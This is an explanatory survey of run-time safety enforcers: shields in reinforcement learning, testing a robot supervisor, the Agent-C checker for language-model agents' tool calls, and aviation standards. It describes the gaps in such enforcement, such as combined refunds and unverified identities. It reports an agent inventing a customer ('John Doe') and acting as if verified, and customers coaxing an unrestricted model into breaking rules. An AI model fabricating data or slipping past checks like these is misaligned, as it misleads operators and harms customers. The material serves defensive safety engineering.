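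Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action, provided the model is right. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The proofs don't depend on the agent's policy, so they hold during training as well as afterwards. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden choice. The second option works even with an already trained agent that wasn't designed for a shield.

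The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the model, not on the size of the agent's network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

### When the model is wrong or incomplete

Suppose the inlet pipe actually delivers 3 litres per second. The shield then allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow. Once the water level does something the model excludes, this shield also stops restricting the agent, because under the game's rules the agent wins if the model is wrong.

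A more cautious model makes such surprises less likely but leaves fewer permitted actions, and sometimes none. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, no action by a delivery drone can rule out a collision if other aircraft behave very erratically. They therefore use a probabilistic shield, which blocks an action only if the probability of a violation within a set number of steps would be too high.

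Such a shield may limit the risk of each decision without limiting the risk of the whole run. In one of their examples, the probability of failure over four steps must not exceed 10%. At each step the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails 10% of the time. If the shield ignores risks already taken, it permits the risky action every time, and the total probability of failure can reach 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To enforce the limit for the whole run, the shield must account for past risks.

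Designers seldom start with a complete and accurate model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues therefore learn one from the agent's own traces and rebuild the shield as they collect more data. The later shields prevented many violations on simulated slippery grids, but the first shield permits every action, so the agent may break the rule while it collects data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in the learned model and proves that its shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under that model.

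Other methods assume more about the environment, so they have less to learn. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the possible states and transitions as known and estimates only the transition probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that a shielded agent may still break the rule if the assumed structure is wrong. The model might omit a wall, for example.

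The shield also needs to know which state the agent is in. If a neural network infers this from camera images, its mistakes can make a dangerous action look safe. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that a meaningful guarantee requires an accurate model of these errors, which often don't follow simple statistical patterns. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the network output a set of possible states, calibrated on labelled examples to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield can then restrict the agent to actions that are safe in every state in the set. But this guarantee covers each prediction separately. If each set has a 99% chance of containing the true state, independently of the others, the probability that a hundred in a row do is only 37%. The guarantee also depends on the operational distribution,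 because the labelled examples must resemble the situations the agent meets in use.

### Testing a robot's safety supervisor completely

Even if the design of an enforcer is correct, its code may not be. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) proposes a way to prove the code correct by testing. Its example is a work cell where a person and a robot share a welding and assembly task. A supervisor watches for three kinds of danger, such as the person coming close to the active welder. It responds to each danger and lets normal work resume once the danger is over. Each danger is inactive, active or mitigated, so the supervisor has at most 3³ = 27 control states.

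A program uses a probabilistic model of the cell to choose supervisor behaviour that keeps the calculated risk of an accident within a limit. It then translates this behaviour into C++ code for the robot and, separately, into a simpler reference machine for testing. The tests are necessary because the code generator is hard to verify.

The test suite is built the same way as the one for the freight-train controller, with input classes derived from the guards and a complete suite generated by the H-method. If the code passes, it produces the same outputs as the reference machine for every input sequence, provided the two have the same guards and the same number of control states. Gleirscher and Peleska check both conditions by static analysis.

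The testing tools might also contain errors that hide faults in the supervisor. Gleirscher and Peleska propose a check for each possibility:

- **The reference machine is wrong.** Testers compare the suite with the behaviour of the original model.
- **The theory is wrong.** Researchers have already used proof assistants to check the proofs of methods about as complex as the H-method.
- **The test generator leaves out a test.** A separate program checks that the suite contains every test the theory requires.
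- **The program that runs the tests hides failures.** Testers create altered copies of the supervisor's code and confirm that the suite rejects every copy that behaves differently.

The paper describes work in progress and demonstrates the approach on this one example. The proof covers the supervisor's outputs, but whether accidents are rare enough still depends on the model of the work cell, including its assumptions about how people behave.

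### Checking a language model's tool calls

For a language-model agent, the enforcer can sit between the model and its tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Agent-C. One of its rules for an online shop requires the agent to find a customer account by email address before looking up an order, and the order must belong to that account. Rules can also refer to the shop's stored data, so they can require, for example, that a refund go to the original payment method or a gift card.

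One check satisfies a "before" rule for every later refund. To allow only one refund per check, the shop would have to record which checks the agent has already used and write the rule to use that record.

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C reads the relevant stored data and adds the call to the trace so far. It translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, or if the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message and executes nothing.

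Kamath and colleagues call a trace compliant if at least one continuation satisfies the rules. They prove that if a trace is compliant and Agent-C lets a call through, the extended trace is compliant too. The proof is short because the algorithm releases a call only after the solver approves it. By induction, every run that ends normally is compliant.

A trace complies with a "never" rule if it hasn't broken the rule so far, and with a duty such as "close every file you open" even while a file is still open. If the model tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the theorem doesn't cover that run.

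Agent-C's check is also weaker than a shield's, because it ensures only that some continuation satisfies the rules, not that the agent can keep them whatever happens. Suppose the agent must send a receipt after every refund, but may send a receipt only after a manager has approved it. Agent-C lets the agent issue the refund first, since the manager might approve the receipt later. If the manager declines, the agent can't follow both rules. A shield would block the refund until the manager had approved the receipt.

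The experiments used τ-bench, which has 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, all with simulated customers. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with unrestricted agents and two other enforcers. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules, while DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge. In the table, "compliant" is the percentage of tasks without a violation, and "successful" is the percentage that the agent also completed correctly.

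| Model | Enforcer | Shop: compliant | Shop: successful | Airline: compliant | Airline: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
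| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

The theorem predicts perfect compliance, so the success rates are more informative than the compliance rates. Agent-C raised success rates for every model, although AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks. In 17 further shop tasks, the customer tried to make the agent break the rules. Unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of these, but never with Agent-C. Enforcement slowed Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds per ordinary task.

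### What an enforcer can't guarantee

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, obtained much worse results on the same benchmark with a language model as the enforcer. The same model planned, acted and checked its own proposals. When GPT-OSS-20B handled the shop tasks, the checks intercepted 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, but the agent completed at most 0.6% of tasks without a violation. Across all settings, the checks at least doubled the number of tokens the agents used. The enforcer let a proposal through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs, so it explains little of the poor results.

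Much more often, the model invented customer details. In one run without the enforcer, a customer hesitated to share any, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent went on as if it had verified the customer.

A rule about the order of calls can't prevent this, because the required call did take place. The symbol "verified" didn't match the fact it should represent. Agent-C's rule for order lookups has the same gap, since it accepts any email address, wherever the model got it. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in earlier tool results. For the shop, such a program would also have to accept details that the customer has typed, so it would stop identities the model invented but not stolen ones the customer supplied.

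An enforcer also applies a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop's written policy, and a small agent scored exactly the same with these rules as with hand-written ones. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy, and the benchmark can't reveal a missing rule that none of its tasks involve. Testing the rules on traces they should reject is still useful.

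Actions that are each allowed can also cause harm in combination. If the limit is 100 dollars per refund, an agent can send one customer ten refunds of 100 dollars. Dantas and colleagues observe that the guarantees of run-time monitors for language-model agents cover only single steps or short horizons. An enforcer that keeps a running total for each customer would catch the ten refunds, but somebody has to think of that rule first, and it would still miss refunds that one person spreads across ten accounts.

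A shield always leaves the agent a permitted action as long as the shield's model holds, but that action may achieve nothing. For agents that can't see the full state, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* describes shields that ensure the agent eventually reaches its goal with probability one, but they don't limit how long that takes. When no permitted action helps, the agent can hand the case to a person. An agent running under Agent-C did this when a customer insisted on a refund to a different account.

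An enforcer's effect on performance depends largely on what the agent does after a rejection. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with a fixed one, so an agent can learn to work within the shield's limits. An agent that has already been trained has to find another route during the task. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, agents usually failed to do so, whereas Agent-C's agents completed more tasks than unrestricted ones. The two studies used different models and enforcement methods, so comparing them doesn't show which part of the design caused the difference.

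### What aviation rules accept

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. It assigns each program a level from A to E, depending on how serious a failure would be. Developers must trace each requirement to the code, test it, and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The standard sets no failure rate for software, so developers don't have to run the impractically long tests needed to demonstrate one. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

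A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers have to justify the method's assumptions and still run some tests on the real hardware. A small enforcer fits these rules well. Gleirscher and Peleska designed their checks of the testing tools because standards for safety-critical systems require evidence that the tools don't hide errors.

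Assurance methods for conventional software suit neural networks badly, because a few tests can exercise all of a network's code and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that detailed requirements derived step by step, as for conventional software, may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour.

DO-178C provides for safety monitors, which play much the same role as an enforcer. If a monitor protects against a function's dangerous failures, developers can assign the function the lower software level that corresponds to losing it. They assign the higher level to the monitor, which must detect the relevant failures and be independent of the function, so that one fault can't disable both. A monitor helps less when losing the function is itself dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft that can't land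 without it.

EASA is still preparing European rules for learned components. It distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (level 2) and AI that acts with little or no human intervention (level 3). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal, published in November 2025, prepares for requirements at levels 1 and 2, and a second one, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA published a draft update of its guidance in June 2026. In a paper for a conference that September, it still listed reinforcement learning and large language models among the emerging technologies to discuss.

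The same paper makes an argument similar to the case for an enforcer about the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on its outputs in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool must be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.
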